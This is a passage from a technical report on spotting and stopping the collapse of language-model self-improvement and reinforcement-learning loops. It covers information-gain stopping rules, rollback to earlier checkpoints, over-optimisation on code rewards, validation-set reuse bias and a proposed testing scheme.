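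Zhang also built a controller that reduced the share of synthetic text in response to signals such as falling entropy. The controller prevented collapse in the story experiments, with a final perplexity of 11.9. Holding the share constant at the controller's average gave a slightly better (lower) perplexity of 10.9, but Zhang could only choose that constant after running the controller.

For agents that take many turns per task, developers can also monitor the number of turns. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which this number changed about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. It suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening once the number passes roughly 1.5 times its usual level.

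*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that also earn rewards for accurate predictions. Its alarm goes off when three conditions hold simultaneously: entropy has fallen, the agent's predictions are nearly perfect, and length is close to its limit. The researchers set the thresholds using four runs that had collapsed. The alarm then went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before three other collapses, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. This is promising, but three collapses are too few to estimate how often the alarm would miss one.

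### Learnable information gain

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, looked for a warning of decline in the training data. They ran a self-play loop on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds, using the MATH dataset. Held-out accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. Reward variance, policy entropy and two measures of repeated wording all fluctuated without giving a usable warning.

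The paper first calls this loop R-Zero but later describes it as a plain loop that the researchers built themselves and checked against true answers. The R-Zero run in their comparison of methods peaked in round 9.

Pass@8 didn't predict the decline in the plain loop either, since it peaked in the same round as pass@1. In that round, the entropy over distinct solution paths was only 3% lower than in the round before. It fell another 36% by round 15, so it tracked the decline without predicting it.

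Wang and colleagues' own measure is called learnable information gain. After each round, they fine-tune a small language model, the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, on that round's questions and answers. They then use it to score the next round. If q is the small model's distribution, the cost of a text is its average −log q per token, and the gain in round t is

Cₜ = (average cost of round t's texts) − (average cost of round t − 1's texts)

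with q fitted to round t − 1 in both terms. A positive gain means that the new texts are harder to predict than the old ones.

To see what this measures, let pₜ be the distribution of texts in round t. The average cost is a cross-entropy, so it equals H(pₜ) + KL(pₜ ‖ q). Subtracting the same expression for the previous round gives

Cₜ = [KL(pₜ ‖ q) − KL(pₜ₋₁ ‖ q)] + [H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁)]

If the small model fits the previous round exactly, q equals pₜ₋₁ and the second divergence is zero. What remains is

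Cₜ = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) + H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁)

The gain is the distance between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. If the rounds are identical, the gain is zero no matter how badly the small model fits.

For example, suppose a loop writes two kinds of text, and last round 90% were of the common kind and 10% of the rare kind:

| Next round | KL divergence | Change in entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
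| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.51 | +0.37 | 0.88 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.07 | −0.27 | −0.20 |

The gain is large when a loop becomes more varied, but it can be negative when the loop narrows, even though the data changed. This makes the measure suitable for detecting the narrowing described in earlier sections.

Despite its name, learnable information gain also counts randomness. Random text is hard to predict, so a loop that degenerated into nonsense could show a large gain and never trigger the alarm. Epiplexity, the measure that Liu and colleagues used, excludes this kind of randomness.

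### How well the stopping rule worked

Wang and colleagues stop a loop when the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. They tested the rule on recorded 15-round runs of six methods. Four were the plain loop and three methods from earlier sections. The other two were SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own, and R-Diverse, which tries to keep self-written problems varied.

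The table gives accuracy on MATH, with the chosen round in brackets. Validation stopping ends training once held-out accuracy has not improved for two rounds and returns the best checkpoint so far.

| Method | Round 15 | Validation stopping | Information gain | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 28.9% | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) |
| STaR | 36.4% | 45.2% (8) | 44.9% (6) | 45.4% (9) |
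| SPIN | 37.4% | 47.6% (7) | 46.6% (6) | 47.6% (7) |
| Absolute Zero | 41.6% | 48.1% (8) | 47.2% (7) | 48.3% (9) |
| R-Zero | 44.3% | 48.6% (10) | 47.9% (8) | 48.7% (9) |
| R-Diverse | 45.5% | 49.6% (9) | 48.4% (7) | 49.9% (8) |
| Average | 39.0% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 47.2% |

Stopping by either rule avoids most of the performance loss from running the loops to the end. Ordinary validation did slightly better, so the main reason to use information gain is that it needs no labelled answers. Information gain stopped five of the six loops one to three rounds before their peak, but they lost little performance as a result.

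In separate runs with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and Qwen3-4B on programming problems, the gain first dropped below the threshold one round before the peak. When a loop switched from maths to programming, the drop came two rounds after the peak unless the researchers refitted the small model to the new task. The extra computation was 1% to 4%.

The comparison doesn't include the obvious baseline of stopping every loop after the same number of rounds. The rule stopped every loop between rounds 4 and 8, so stopping all of them at round 6 might have worked nearly as well. A fixed limit would be harder to choose for a new task, but these six runs can't show how much the measure improves on one.

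### When the decline takes only a few steps

Checking once per round is too slow if a model can lose most of its ability within the round. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems, with a reward of 1 for code that passed the tests and 0 otherwise. In a single run with one random seed, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps but was near zero by step 200. Scores also rose and then fell in shorter runs at both sizes.

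For the main comparison, Lin divided training into ten campaigns of 20 steps, each starting from a checkpoint of the previous one. The standard version used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and always continued from the latest checkpoint. Lin tested three changes:

- **Early stopping** continues from the checkpoint with the highest score. It sets the length of the next campaign to three steps more than the last one took to peak, within limits of 8 and 20.
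- **Memory between campaigns** compares each campaign's final score with its peak, then uses this record to decide whether to keep the same settings, run a short trial or reject the result.
- **GRPO** replaces REINFORCE as the training method.

These are the 7B model's scores at the end of the tenth campaign:

| Training method | Control | End score | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
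| REINFORCE | Memory | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE | Early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | None | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO | Memory | 20.4% | 10.9–28.6% | 5 |
| GRPO | Early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the standard version's score, but the intervals are wide and overlap. With the 3B model, memory scored highest at 9.5%, compared with 8.2% for early stopping and 4.9% for the standard version. The interval for memory's advantage over the standard version runs from 0.4 to 8.9 points.

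The untrained 7B model scored 25.0%, higher than every end score in the table. By this measure, the remedies limited the decline but produced no net improvement. However, scores depended heavily on the test used. After five standard campaigns, the 7B model scored 12.3% on one set of Python problems and 41.5% on another.

### Why GRPO didn't remove the drop

Under REINFORCE, the 7B model's score within a campaign peaked at 34.3% on average and ended at 16.6%. Under GRPO, it peaked at 36.9% and ended at 20.4%. GRPO raised both the peak and the final score, but the score still fell by about 17 points.

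Lin attributes the drop to over-optimisation, in which the model keeps narrowing around patterns that earned rewards until it loses more general programming skills. GRPO makes the updates less noisy, but it still optimises the same reward on the same problems and cannot detect when performance has passed its peak. According to Lin, GRPO's advantage came from carrying more of each campaign's progress into the next.

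Some of the 17-point drop from the peak to the final reading may be noise. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed readings is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the model's true score stayed flat and each reading varied with a standard deviation of 9 points, the peak would exceed the final reading by about 17 points on average. On average, 78% of the drop came in a single step, which could reflect a sudden collapse or noisy readings. Noise can't explain the long training run, where the score fell from 81% to nearly zero.

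The same problem affects Lin's direct test of rollback. Another 20 steps of training ended at 81% from the step-50 checkpoint and at 0% from the collapsed step-150 checkpoint. But the average scores over those 20 steps were 27% and 24%, so the final scores exaggerate the difference.

Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of three runs, by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The other run peaked at 35% in its last campaign and ended at zero. Lin's rule sets a campaign's length in advance, so it can't end the campaign early when performance falls. Returning the best checkpoint from the final campaign would have avoided the zero.

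A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline either. In a test with three 50-step campaigns, a fairly strong penalty left the model at 7%, 10% and 8%, compared with 6%, 75% and 22% without one. Lin attributes this to the penalty tying each new campaign to the damaged model from the previous one. A rollback should therefore restore the penalty's reference model as well.

### Keeping the peak and raising it

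Stopping can only return the best model that the run has already produced. Wang and colleagues separated this benefit from others by changing one part of their method at a time and averaging over seven maths benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No stopping rule or reweighting | 50.2% |
| Stopping rule only | 52.5% |
| Stopping rule, with more weight on novel texts | 53.6% |
| Both, followed by training on outside questions | 55.7% |

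The stopping rule avoided a loss, the reweighting changed the update, and the outside questions added information that the loop hadn't generated. Wang and colleagues chose questions that differed from the previous round's texts and resembled those the model had got wrong. They kept only the questions, so the model still wrote the answers.

Stopping in time can be combined with any of the other ways to raise a plateau described in earlier sections, such as larger groups of answers or criticism between attempts. It also gives the next method a better model to start from.

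The checkpoint with the highest score isn't always the best one for starting reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a late fine-tuning checkpoint of a 30-billion-parameter model had a higher pass@1 than an earlier one but collapsed during reinforcement learning. The mismatch between its training and inference computations was about five times as large as the earlier checkpoint's.

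Waiting too long can also increase the real data and training needed for recovery. Zhang took checkpoints from one collapsing run and briefly retrained them with 0.5% real data. Perplexity fell to 64 for the generation-2 checkpoint, but only to 124 for the generation-8 checkpoint. With 10% real data and four times as many steps, all the checkpoints recovered to between 37 and 41, so timing mattered most when real data was scarce.

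### How repeated selection weakens a validation set

Every stopping rule based on a validation set favours candidates that scored well by luck. With 16 test problems and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of a score is 12.5 points. If four equally good candidates have independent errors, the highest score will overstate true accuracy by about 13 points on average. With 256 problems, the overstatement is about 3 points. Real candidates answer the same problems and so share some errors, which makes the overstatement smaller, but reusing the problems for many rounds can make it larger.

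Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much scores overstated accuracy in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each loop kept a new version if it scored higher on a reused set of problems. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate problems by 13 to 20 points when the reused set had 16 problems, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On one task, the loops with 16 problems showed a gain of 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

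A lucky score can also stop a loop too early, because later checkpoints have to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang suspect that something similar happened in their loops, but their experiments don't isolate the effect.

The decline is harder to detect if the model also learns from the validation questions. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), an agent system used the same 20 examples to propose changes and to test them. Its validation score rose by 24.4 points. Its score on a separate test was up 5.1 points after the first round, but by round 10 it was 2.2 points below its starting level.

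Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tried to make it safe to reuse a test. In an experiment with 2,000 validation examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover in each of 200 rounds. Always accepting the best apparent improvement led to 75 false improvements over 30 runs, nearly a fifth of accepted changes.

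The REUSE method produced none. The proposer learns only which candidate passed, if any, not the scores. This limits what later candidates can exploit but doesn't remove the problem, because even yes-or-no decisions carry information about the test. For example, with eight candidates per round, ten rounds with two acceptances have 2,880 possible histories (45 pairs of rounds times 8² pairs of winners). REUSE divides its permitted error rate among all possible histories, so it requires stronger evidence as the number of histories grows.

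The final programs were about equally good, scoring 7.02 points above the start with REUSE and 7.04 with the simple rule. In this experiment, false improvements made the record of progress less trustworthy but did little harm to the result. The experiment also didn't involve training a language model's weights.

### A practical validation scheme

The experiments support using different tests for different decisions. The combination below is a proposal, and the evidence for its parts varies:

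| Part | Purpose | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Working validation set | Measure pass@1 and pass@k every round | Good for pass@1 in Wang and colleagues' six loops, less consistent for pass@k |
| Fresh sealed test | Measure the real gain after selection | Direct for rewritten instructions, indirect for trained weights |
| Tests outside the training task | Find damage to other skills | Several experiments found such damage, but none of them tested these scores as a stopping rule |
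| Rollback rule | Return to the best checkpoint after a decline | Good across rounds, mixed within short campaigns |
| Periodic outside data | Restart progress after a plateau | One positive result in Wang and colleagues' loop, while the best schedule is unknown |

The smaller the decline to be detected, the larger the working set should be. If two checkpoints give different results on 20% of 400 problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.2/400), or 2.2 points. So 400 problems are enough to detect the plain loop's 14-point fall, but not to choose between checkpoints one point apart.

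Small differences between checkpoints may not be worth acting on. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared ways to pick a checkpoint from 60 ordinary fine-tuning runs on maths. With about 300 validation problems, choosing the most accurate checkpoint gained 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last. Checkpoint selection therefore matters mainly when a run declines.

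A reasonable rule is to pause training after two rounds without improvement and return to the best checkpoint, as in Wang and colleagues' validation stopping. In reinforcement learning, developers should also save checkpoints and run a small test every few steps, since performance can start and finish falling within one round. Warning signs in entropy or an agent's behaviour can trigger an extra test, but they produce too many false alarms to justify a rollback by themselves.

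Developers should not use the sealed test for training, prompt writing or checkpoint selection. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused problems removed the average bias in the reported gain. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred problems. Once developers use the result to choose what to do next, the test has become part of selection and they need a new one.

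Developers should add outside data to the training set only after checking that it doesn't overlap with either test. To find out whether the data helps, they can continue training two copies of the best checkpoint for the same number of steps, one with the new data and one without. If they trained only the copy with the new data, they might credit the data with an improvement that came from rolling back to that checkpoint.
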